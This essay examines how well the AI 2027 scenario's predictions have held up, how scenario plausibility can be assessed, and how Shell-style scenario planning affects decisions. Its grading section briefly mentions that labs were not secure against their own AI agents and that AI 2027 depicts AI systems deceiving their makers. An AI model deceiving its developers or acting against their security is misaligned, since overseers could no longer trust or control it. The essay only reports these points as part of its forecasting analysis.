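By April 2026, an independent tracker run from Hamburg had followed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* for about a year. AI agents gathered the evidence, and the tracker's owner approved each change of status. The tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable.

Counting the first three groups as hits gives a hit rate of 27 out of 53, or 51%. Excluding the emerging and untestable predictions raises it to 27 out of 31, or 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions as hits gives 14 out of 53, or 26%. The 51% figure counts a prediction for late 2027 as a failure even though its deadline hasn't passed. The 87% figure may be too high because, like any score taken before the deadlines, it includes early successes but not later misses, and a prediction that is on track today may still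 fail.

The tracker's owner described the 51% as broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a pace. If every event in the story took 50% longer than predicted, the pace would be 67% and no dated prediction would come true on time.

The tracker showed a pattern that the authors' average had hidden. Most of the predicted AI capabilities were arriving later than forecast, while the predicted developments in security and government were arriving earlier. The main early example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026. The tracker matched it to Agent-2, which appears in the scenario in early 2027, and recorded it as about a year early.

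FutureSearch, a group of forecasters, contributed to the timelines behind *AI 2027* and was the most sceptical of those involved. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the same model, Mythos, with a different passage, in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. By that timeline, Mythos was several months late.

### Choosing what to grade

Graders can choose which parts of a story to grade because it contains hundreds of sentences and nobody agreed beforehand which ones would count. FutureSearch admitted that a story is hard to grade for accuracy and listed parallels instead. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027. In February 2026 the American defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. FutureSearch saw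 the same political logic in both. But in the story the government works closely with the leading company, while the real government was trying to cut a leading company off. Someone looking for parallels could probably have found one if the Pentagon had done the reverse. FutureSearch was more careful about China, whose absence it counted against the story.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their own list of predictions before grading again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, up from 65%. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. These were old, and there are good reasons not to keep grading a project on its first three months. But because the two lists differ, the rise doesn't show how much events had caught up.

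Their biggest error in August was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not risen as predicted. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. In the comments on the forum copy of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and that the survey was more trustworthy than their impression. Another suggestion was to leave the item out, since public attention doesn't make AI advance faster. That makes sense for estimating dates, but less so for grading a scenario about AI's effect on society. Dropping an item after seeing the result would also make the grading less convincing to a sceptic.

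AI Futures Project acknowledged other failures in the same update. In the story's "China Wakes Up" section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened as far as the group knew. By then, OpenBrain is also protected against criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached this level, because neither was secure against its own AI agents.

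The forecasters graded themselves, which is an obvious weakness, but their candour about their errors makes it hard to accuse them of rigging the result. Outside critics mostly objected to the weighting. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own February estimate, the speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Faster research drives the scenario's whole plot, so it arguably deserves more weight than any other item. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, a more direct sign of usefulness, had since risen above the prediction.

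None of these grades includes a baseline. A hit rate of 51% could be excellent or poor, depending on how many of the 53 predictions an informed person would have got right by extending the trends of early 2025, and nobody has worked this out. The closest substitute is other people's forecasts. The 421 respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, but they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, which *AI 2027* got nearly right. Todd found that over the 18 months to October 2026 superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI researchers somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, but progress at 65–90% of the pace it predicted is a smaller error than that of most other forecasters, who underestimated progress.

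A simple hit rate also rewards vague writers because, as Lifland told AXRP, statements that avoid taking a position are more likely to be true.

### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten said that he "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The wave of AI propaganda he predicted didn't arrive. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, sooner than he had predicted, which is the opposite of the error in his later scenario.

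This was impressive forecasting, but the verdict is weak evidence. Its writer was working on *AI 2027* at the time and gave an overall impression without listing the predictions or counting how many came true. Selection also weakens the evidence, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers went back to the post that had turned out well. The 2021 post also had an easier task than *AI 2027*, since it mostly extended existing trends and their effects on society. *AI 2027* does this for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion, for which there is no trend to extend.

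*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard compiled two years later divided the essay into eight predictions. Three were on track (the growth of AI's abilities, of computing power and of investment), one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The hit rate is 3 in 4 counting only the predictions rated on track or wrong, and 3 in 8 counting all of them.

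The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading American ones. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories relied on this prediction, because secrecy gives only a temporary advantage if a rival can download a comparable model within months. The prediction counts as one of eight in a tally, although much of the essay's policy advice depends on it. Some readers disputed the verdict because the best models remain secret. The scorecard's compiler conceded that the verdict depended on reading the claim broadly, and had stated in advance what evidence would reverse it.

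### From behind schedule to ahead of it

*AI 2027* also provides a baseline for new forecasts. Its forecasters compare the pace of events with the detailed path in the scenario and adjust their dates accordingly. Since publication, they have moved the dates both earlier and later.

The forecast dates moved later during 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo thought things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. His median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it, was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought these forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New coding agents had impressed the forecasters, who now thought the length of task AI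 could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. They also cited their own 65% grade. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030.

A larger revision came on 10 November. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development.

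In August, the speed-up of research was well behind the other measures, but three months later it was ahead of the scenario. AI improved in those months, but most of the change came from a single new estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, that range gives a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.6. Zvi, who writes a widely read blog on AI, noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. He agreed that timelines should be shorter but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

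The estimate was also evidence against the forecasting model that the authors built after writing their 2025 scenario. In August, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast as before by November. The scenario had come closer than the model.

Other data from the same month suggest that *AI 2027* was far too optimistic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. On real work, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam calculated that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100, and that the gap had grown between June and October.

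Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR counts the hours that a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. The scenario's authors drew their curve to forecast METR's measure, and they had warned that real work might differ. Naam's figures therefore don't refute the forecast, but they show that the benchmark may reveal little about research inside a company, which is the scenario's subject.

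### Pace and cause

All these grades compare the pace and direction of events with the scenario. They are much weaker evidence of whether events are happening for the reasons the scenario gives.

*AI 2027* attributes faster progress mainly to AI doing the research, and METR's estimate supports this. But Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano could explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic by increased spending and other inputs. If they are right, *AI 2027* could still get a high grade for pace even though its main mechanism had contributed little so far. The cause matters for the next few years because acceleration driven by AI could reinforce itself, while acceleration that depends on spending slows when money runs short.

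Graders can check some causal claims directly. In the story, a model becomes a skilled hacker as a by-product of training for other work, and FutureSearch quotes Anthropic's report that Mythos acquired its abilities this way. This is better evidence for the story than a correct revenue figure, because it concerns why something happened. Such cases are rare so far. The claims that alarmed people most, about AI systems that deceive their makers and a race that leads governments to ignore the warnings, are mostly in parts of the story set in 2027 or later.

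Nobody will ever be able to grade all of *AI 2027*. Its two endings depend on whether the leading company slows down, so at least one will not happen, and no grader can tell whether it would have gone as described. Since August, the authors have also limited their forecasts to what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down, perhaps partly because officials read *AI 2027*, events will fall behind the scenario and its grade for pace will drop, even if reading it helped those officials make a better decision.

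## Can a scenario's plausibility be checked before the events?

A minister who reads a scenario about AI in the 2030s has to decide whether to take it seriously, years before anyone can check it against events. Scenario planners have quality criteria that people can apply as soon as a scenario is written. The usual five are plausibility, internal consistency, relevance, challenge and difference from the other scenarios in the set. Researchers have only recently tried to measure these criteria, and plausibility has proved the hardest to check.

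### The five criteria

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) takes most of its definitions from the scenario planner Ian Wilson, who set them out in 1998. The example of a labour ministry that wants to know how many workers it will have to retrain because of AI shows how a scenario can fail each one.

A scenario is *plausible* if it could happen, however unlikely it is. The ministry should reject a scenario in which the world's computing power grows a thousandfold in a year without anyone building a chip factory or a power station, because that could not happen.

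A scenario is *internally consistent* if all its parts can be true together. For example, AI could be doing nearly all accounting by 2032, or firms could be raising accountants' pay because they can't find enough of them, but a scenario that includes both at the same time is inconsistent.

A scenario is *relevant* if it bears on its users' decision. A credible account of which company wins the market for AI chips would be of little use to the ministry, although it might help an investor.

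A scenario is *challenging* if it gives the organisation reason to question what it already expects. If the ministry expects AI to be a handy assistant for office workers, a scenario in which the assistants get slightly better each year gives it no reason to reconsider that expectation.

The last criterion, *difference*, applies to the whole set of scenarios. Three scenarios in which AI replaces 10%, 12% and 15% of call-centre jobs are effectively the same. The ministry would learn more if the scenarios also differed in whether those workers found other jobs.

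A careful reader who knows the ministry's plans can answer most of these questions from the text. The text alone can't show whether a scenario is plausible, because that depends on the world, and defining "plausible" as "it could happen" gives no way to test it.

### Why unfamiliar futures look implausible

People seem to judge plausibility by their own experience. Derbyshire and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this, including one in which participants in scenario planning judged plausibility by "what has gone on before". This makes it hard for a scenario to be both plausible and challenging. People's expectations also come from experience, so a scenario that departs far from their expectations will usually depart from their experience too.

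The two criteria don't always conflict. When an organisation expects something that the evidence doesn't support, a scenario can be challenging and still be easy to believe once somebody explains it. But meeting both criteria gets harder as the future gets stranger. A planning group that had removed everything far-fetched from its scenarios for 2026 would probably have removed AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem.

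Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" widens the range of outcomes people consider. Planners usually ask for outcomes that are extreme yet still plausible, as in the mining company's example. The researchers recruited 264 graduates online and showed them diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices. Half of the diagrams were simple and half were complex. Everyone saw the current figure (2,989 deaths a month, or a median price of £264,244) and gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year later. One group was asked for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and the third for "probable" values. The average gap between the high and low values was as follows.

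| Word in the question | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

"Plausible" produced a wider gap than "probable" in two columns and a narrower one in the other two. The researchers' tests found a small difference between the two words for house prices and none for deaths. "Surprising" produced significantly wider gaps than either word on both subjects. The house-price result is much more convincing than the result for deaths, which depends on a few enormous answers. In the simple version, the standard deviation for deaths was 124,269, about three times the average.

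Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people tend not to separate plausible futures from probable ones, though it would be too strong to say that people can't tell the words apart.

When the researchers asked what the words meant, people in the "plausible" group distinguished an outcome with strong evidence behind it from one with a coherent causal story and nothing to prevent it. But this distinction hardly affected the numbers they gave.

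The experiment has limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. The participants were not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes on one step of a process that normally takes a group several days. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small one. The question printed in the paper asked for a plausible high or low value without using the word "extreme", and planners who push people towards extremes may get wider answers. A wider range is also not necessarily better, since anyone can produce one by naming an absurd number.

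### Rating the text

People can also check scenarios by grading them. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained participants in this technique, which intelligence analysts use, and asked them what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Participants wrote three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The researchers assessed each scenario for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency.

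The scenarios were more likely to be high quality on coherence than on any other criterion. This suggests that coherence is the easiest quality to achieve, so it is a poor reason on its own to trust a scenario. Participants' first scenarios were also better on relevance and transparency than their later ones. This is inconvenient for planners, who need several good scenarios and usually want the ones that don't come to mind first.

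These five criteria don't cover whether scenarios challenge their users' beliefs or differ from one another, so three similar scenarios that confirm what users already believe could get top marks. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, partly fill this gap for crisis management by adding creativity to their criteria. They also had scholars and practitioners try the method to see whether different raters gave similar marks. Such agreement is necessary because a mark that depends on the rater isn't much use, but raters with the same background can agree and all be wrong.

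Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) rely less on impressions in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable", and they illustrate a set of plausibility indications with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. This lets critics dispute a particular piece of evidence instead of comparing impressions of the whole story, although someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

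Readers who took no part in writing a scenario may not look at the evidence for it. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios?!* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) draws on philosophy, psychology and linguistics to model how such readers judge energy scenarios. In the model, perceived plausibility depends on the scenario's storytelling and structure, on how credible its sources and methods seem, and on the reader's worldview and style of thinking. If the model is right, a single plausibility score for a scenario is misleading, because different readers can be expected to give different scores. For example, a reader who distrusts AI companies may find a story about a reckless laboratory plausible largely because of that distrust.

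### Criteria as formal conditions

Abdelwahed and colleagues don't use raters. Their program, Polyscene, generates a set of scenarios from a model that an analyst writes. The analyst lists the facts that can change, the events that can change them, what each event requires, and what each actor wants. The analyst also names the organisation's concerns, the drivers that distinguish one future from another, and the outcome the organisation expects. The program then searches every sequence of events up to a maximum length. It assigns no probabilities and doesn't rank the results.

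The paper's running example simplifies Shell's position in 1972. Five events are possible: war breaks out in the Middle East, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. The concern is the importer's capacity to withstand economic harm, and the drivers are whether the cartel stays united and war breaks out. Polyscene turns all five quality criteria into conditions.

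| Criterion | Condition in Polyscene | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Actors act for a reason, events connect causally, and no actor acts from a situation that has already occurred in the story | War breaks out, the cartel splits and the economy grows, but nothing follows from the war |
| Consistency | No situation breaks a rule in the model | A divided cartel maintains an embargo |
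| Relevance | At least one concern ends up changed | War and resupply leave the importer's capacity as it was |
| Challenge | The drivers don't all end as expected | The cartel is united and the region is at peace |
| Difference | No two scenarios end with the same driver values | Two stories that differ only in whether the war or the split comes first |

The model allows 14 sequences of at most three events, including the one in which nothing happens. Only two satisfy the conditions. In one, war leads to resupply and then to an embargo; in the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

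The authors then modelled conflict among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. With up to five events, Polyscene produced eight scenarios, which together put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Three of those five pairs fought by the start of 2026 (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten did. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2% chance of including all three.

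Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, however, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have named some of these pairs. The model was also built after the wars had happened, and the paper presents the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. The stories are less convincing than the list of wars. In the scenario that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support against Russia. Few readers would find that believable, but the scenario meets every formal condition.

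Polyscene can check a story only against its model. When drought restricted traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail. No scenario could include this because the model of shipping had no railway.

This is a serious limitation for transformative AI. The war model could use an existing catalogue of international events, but an analyst would have to invent most of the list for AI, and anything the analyst failed to imagine would be missing. The plausibility condition also requires actors to have stated aims, so anyone who modelled an AI system as an actor would have to specify its aims, which was largely guesswork even in *AI 2027*. Checking consistency suits a computer better, because people easily overlook a contradiction between two pages of a long story.

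### AI developments without a precedent

If users judge plausibility largely by how probable a scenario seems, planners who ask for plausible extremes will get something close to the group's unstated forecast. They will lose the advantages of stating probabilities, such as being able to check them later, without getting the wider range of futures that was supposed to compensate.

The effect should be worst for transformative AI, because nobody alive has experienced a change on that scale. Readers who compare scenarios with their experience will tend to rate those that describe such a change as less plausible, and if planners trim a set to suit those readers, it will lean towards futures like Slow Burn. The British officials kept Take-Off in their set, perhaps because their method selected for diversity, so a scenario didn't need to feel familiar to be included.

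Treating strangeness as a merit would be just as wrong, since most strange futures never happen. A sensible compromise is to ask for surprising outcomes first, then ask what evidence supports each step towards them. In one such scenario, AI automates AI research and soon afterwards becomes superintelligent. There is good evidence that AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, and some evidence that it speeds up their research. The evidence that this speed-up will sustain itself is much weaker. People who disagree about the scenario can at least identify which step they disagree on, though they still can't check that step before the events.

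Even a scenario that passes every check may not match what happens. In Wicke and colleagues' earlier version of the refugee study, *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), 40 Turkish students wrote three to six scenarios each. Over half of the scenarios were rated "high" in quality. The students' first scenarios contained up to 17 unrequested forecasts each, and on average only 45% of the forecasts were accurate.

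A high-quality scenario won't necessarily influence its users either. Schmidt-Scheele describes perceived plausibility as necessary but not sufficient for people to use a scenario. Officials can find a scenario entirely plausible and still carry on as before.

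## What do practitioners mean by cognitive shift, improved options and motivated change?

Impact criteria concern three effects that planners want scenarios to have on their users. A *cognitive shift* is a change in how users understand their situation, including their assumptions. *Improved options* are new or better courses of action that users would not otherwise have considered. *Motivated change* means the decisions and actions that users take because of the scenarios.

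Practitioners tend to state these aims separately. The literature review *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* lists them among other claimed benefits and attributes each to different authors. Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons nearly combined them in a 2015 article on Pierre Wack, the Shell planner. According to Futurescreening's (2015) summary of the article, scenarios must at least connect to strategy and options, and their main purpose is to change how decision-makers see the world so that they act with a wider view. In this account, people first see their situation differently, then find more things they could do, and then do some of them. Wack learned at Shell that this sequence easily fails.

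### Shell's oil scenarios

In the late 1960s Shell used a planning system that covered six years and assumed existing trends would continue. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that longer-range studies cast doubt on that assumption by suggesting that the oil market, long oversupplied, would soon favour sellers, and that Persian Gulf governments would limit production to make their reserves last. Shell began to experiment with scenarios in 1971.

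One of the four scenarios in the first set continued existing trends. In the other three, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take after a renegotiation due in 1975, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power displaced some oil. Each scenario was consistent and the set covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use it because it gave them no basis for judgement. Wack did not think that uncertainty itself frightened them, since they regularly risked millions of dollars on exploratory drilling, but there they had geological theory and comparable sites to go on.

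The planners therefore studied the oil-exporting countries one by one, comparing each country's reserves with its ability to spend oil income usefully. No country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had the oil but could not have spent the money usefully, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. These findings made a shortage look very likely.

In September 1972 the planners presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, and the scenarios differed in how the world responded. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote the B scenarios to show managers how much they took for granted in their own expectations. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters who were willing to exchange their reserves for money that inflation would erode, and no war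 or accident while nobody had spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of large enough discoveries. Even with only three regions, if discoveries were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or about 3%.

Top management responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and by informally warning the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The planners then held long meetings with the next level of managers, who seemed so appreciative that the planners thought they had won most of them over. But over the following months the planners found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios.

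Wack called this a shock. He had been trying to produce a good document, but he now wanted to change each manager's "microcosm", the mental model of the world that the manager used to make decisions. The 1973 scenarios were therefore blunter. The planners told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. They also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. The oil crisis began that October and, by Wack's account, convinced any managers who still had doubts.

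### Why scholars dispute the result

*Harvard Business Review*'s introduction to Wack's article says the scenarios prepared Shell for the crisis, though not for its timing. It adds that Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while competitors were stockpiling. A Shell interviewee told EarthSky that the company made good decisions in the 1970s because it had understood the problem in advance. According to Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, Shell reportedly rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, though scholars dispute whether scenario planning was the cause.

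There is good reason to doubt that scenarios explain how Shell handled the 1973 oil crisis. Most of the testimony comes from Shell or its former planners, and nobody can observe how Shell would have responded without scenarios. Decentralisation is a rival explanation, since Wack himself says that Shell was already more decentralised than its competitors and that decentralising further helped it adjust faster. The crisis itself could also explain Shell's changes, because any oil company would have reconsidered its plans after October 1973. The best evidence for the scenarios would therefore be investments that Shell changed before then. Wack's article describes the planners' warnings in detail but doesn't name a refinery or tanker order that Shell cancelled because of them.

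Shell's record also looks less impressive when people count the failures. strategy+business cites extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid, and its damaging 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil-storage facility at sea. These failures don't refute the claim about 1973, but judging the method by 1973 and 1981 alone would overstate its success, because those are its two best cases.

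Historians disagree with the planners even about what the scenarios were for. Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell used them strategically to answer two groups that were presenting oil as a limited resource: OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and the Club of Rome, which warned of limits to growth. On this reading, Shell also used the scenarios to promote a picture of a future oil market full of innovation. Changing its managers' thinking would then be only part of what the company wanted.

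It is also unclear whether plausibility-based scenarios deserve the credit for Shell's success, if it was one. Harvard Business Review (2013) maintains that Shell-style planning was never really about prediction. Yet Wack says that the A family of scenarios emerged as the most likely outcome in 1972, and that by 1973 the planners considered a disruption inevitable. They were right about the disruption but wrong about its date by about two years. Some of the credit may therefore belong to a good forecast, with the B scenarios used to persuade managers to believe it.

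### Seeing the present differently

Planners who want a cognitive shift usually start with what users already expect. The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* reports that Shell's planners concluded managers wouldn't take a scenario seriously if it didn't match their "memories of the future". For this reason, Wack always included one scenario without surprises, although he thought such futures rarely happened. Arie de Geus, a later head of planning at Shell, called the process "planning as learning". He believed long-lived companies survive by noticing signs of change and acting before a crisis.

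Planners at Oxford call the change they want "reframing". Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, start from the "ghost scenario", the future that an organisation's strategy is based on, though no one has written it down. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 of these unwritten assumptions. The company had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. After working through a scenario in which efforts to cut emissions fell short, managers saw climate change as a threat to the crops they buy.

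The insurer Unum Limited did the same with AI. Its executives in Britain expected AI to disrupt employment moderately, which matters to Unum because it sells staff benefits to employers. Workshop participants received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create highly skilled jobs or displace workers on a large scale, and worked out how each could come true by 2040. Unum reported seeing more clearly how these uncertainties might affect its strategy. Two of the article's four authors worked at Fazer and Unum, so they knew the companies well but were hardly independent of them.

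A good sign of a cognitive shift is that users can name an assumption they had not noticed before and now explain a familiar fact differently. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2008), in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, describe a whisky-bottling company they call ABC Co., whose managers were proud of how flexibly they served customers. During the exercise, the managers realised that this flexibility was very expensive. They were paying for large stocks of bottles and labels, and rearranging production whenever a customer ordered late, so they were carrying risks that belonged to their suppliers and customers. Interviews before the exercise showed that they had wanted little more than to bottle 25% more whisky.

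Enthusiasm is easy to mistake for a cognitive shift. The Shell managers who enjoyed the 1972 meetings would presumably have rated them highly in a feedback survey, but most of their departments carried on as before. People can also use the scenarios' names in meetings without changing their minds about anything.

### Finding better options

After testing their strategies against the scenarios, users keep the ones that work in most futures, drop or postpone those that depend on a single future, and try to make the rest more flexible. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) compares a flexible strategy to a financial option, in which a buyer pays a small amount now for the right to decide later. For example, a company unsure about demand can build a factory in stages. This may look worse than building it all at once if managers consider only the future they expect.

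Schoemaker and Phadnis report that senior transport experts first wanted to start several large infrastructure projects immediately, but after considering four scenarios they preferred to build some of them in stages. They also describe a chemical producer they call Alchemy, which tested its supply-chain strategy for Asia against four scenarios around 2011. Its managers prioritized initiatives that could succeed in several scenarios. By mid-2014 these had advanced smoothly, while the company was suspending those suited to only one. The best evidence of improved options is a record like this of what users were considering before the exercise, what they added or dropped, and why.

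In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project recommends a similar test, in which people with a policy proposal write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test, and that their supporters can improve them once they see where they fail. The test is useful for finding a missing step, but it is weaker than Alchemy's because the supporter chooses the future, and a policy that works in that future may fail in most others.

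The same weakness can make a company's strategy look better than it is, because plans tested only against mild futures will survive them all. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many companies treated the work as box-ticking, gave few details of how they had built the scenarios, and were vague about how the results affected their decisions. Only some showed concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management. Wade and colleagues warned that differences in method made it possible for firms to pick favourable futures.

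### Acting on the scenarios

Evidence of motivated change is a decision, budget or rule that someone can trace to the exercise. Rolls-Royce's rule for investment proposals is a clear case, because it refers directly to the company's scenarios. Another is ABC Co., where a director recalled, about 18 months after the exercise, presenting its results to the group's board, and said the company had since changed from an independent bottler into the unit that ran the whole group's supply chain.

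In Wack's account, scenarios lead to action by giving a large organisation a shared picture of its situation. Once managers from Finland to New Zealand knew what Shell's planners meant by "the rapids", each could prepare in a way that suited the local market, without waiting for instructions. Schoemaker and Phadnis place more emphasis on routine. In their view, scenario planning became established at Shell only after the company had trained people and redesigned its planning system.

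Announcements are weaker evidence than decisions. Ramírez and colleagues also describe an exercise at Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, whose leaders said afterwards that they wanted to start new programmes in education and scholarly communication. Most of this was still an intention when the article appeared.

Even when a scenario exercise is followed by a real change, the change may have another cause. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team proposed in the mid-2000s that the centre could link NASA with commercial and international partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The centre later formed alliances, worked with industry and created the post of chief technologist. González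 and Heracleous believe the exercise introduced the idea, and they may be right, since one of them has worked at NASA for more than thirty years. But private companies did start flying astronauts, which would have given the centre a reason to seek partners anyway.

### Where the chain breaks

Insight can do harm when it doesn't lead to a workable option. Wright and colleagues compare ABC Co. with a large corporation they call Beta Co., where nine senior managers already suspected that their main product was becoming obsolete. The scenarios confirmed that new technology would eventually replace it. The managers devised several alternative strategies, but none worked across the range of futures, so the company carried on as before.

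Wright and colleagues explain this with a theory from the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. When people see serious risks in both staying and changing, and have no hope of finding a better solution, they protect themselves from the stress by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. Beta's managers had done all three in interviews before the exercise, and the scenarios made the problem more painful without making it easier to solve. Wright and colleagues suggest using such interviews to find out whether an organisation is ready for scenarios. That seems sensible, although they base the advice on two companies whose results they already knew.

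In other cases the insight never reaches anyone who can use it. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe managers at an American transport company who had lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show their scenarios to the top executives because they feared the scenarios would look like fiction. At a city water utility, the planners passed their scenarios on, but most operational managers didn't know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

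Users may also find good options but lack the power to carry them out. In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright discuss exercises for farmers and other local communities, whose plans may conflict with the interests of powerful people. Officials or companies can publicly support such a plan while privately obstructing it. Cairns and Wright cite a review of 23 projects involving local people, which found evidence of effects lasting more than a year in only two. The other 21 may also have had lasting effects, since few researchers go back to check.

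People can also act without changing their thinking. The Australian companies published climate scenarios because they had to, and some apparently learned little. Rolls-Royce's rule could also become a formality if staff began pasting a standard paragraph about the three scenarios into every proposal. An evaluator who counted only actions would record both cases as successes.

### A three-level framework

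Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023), who work on urban transport, separate three things that an evaluator of scenarios might assess in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*: the impact on the system, the impact on practitioners, and the quality of the scenarios. "Impact on the system" means the consequences within a scenario, such as a city's greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 if that future came about, rather than the good that the exercise does in the world. The impact on practitioners is how working with scenarios affects the people involved, and it includes cognitive shift, improved options and motivated change.

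For an AI scenario, an estimate of how many jobs disappear in it belongs to the first level, a change in a minister's plans to the second, and the consistency of the story to the third. People often confuse the first two. A report that AI could displace millions of workers may seem influential just because the impact it describes is large.

Gall and colleagues suspect that the most powerful aspect of scenario planning is its effect on practitioners, and they give three reasons why so few people have measured it. Many other things happen to an organisation over the years a scenario covers, so it is hard to tell which changes the scenario caused. Consultants do much of the work under confidentiality agreements. Participants may also have left the organisation by the time anyone tries to find out what they learned.

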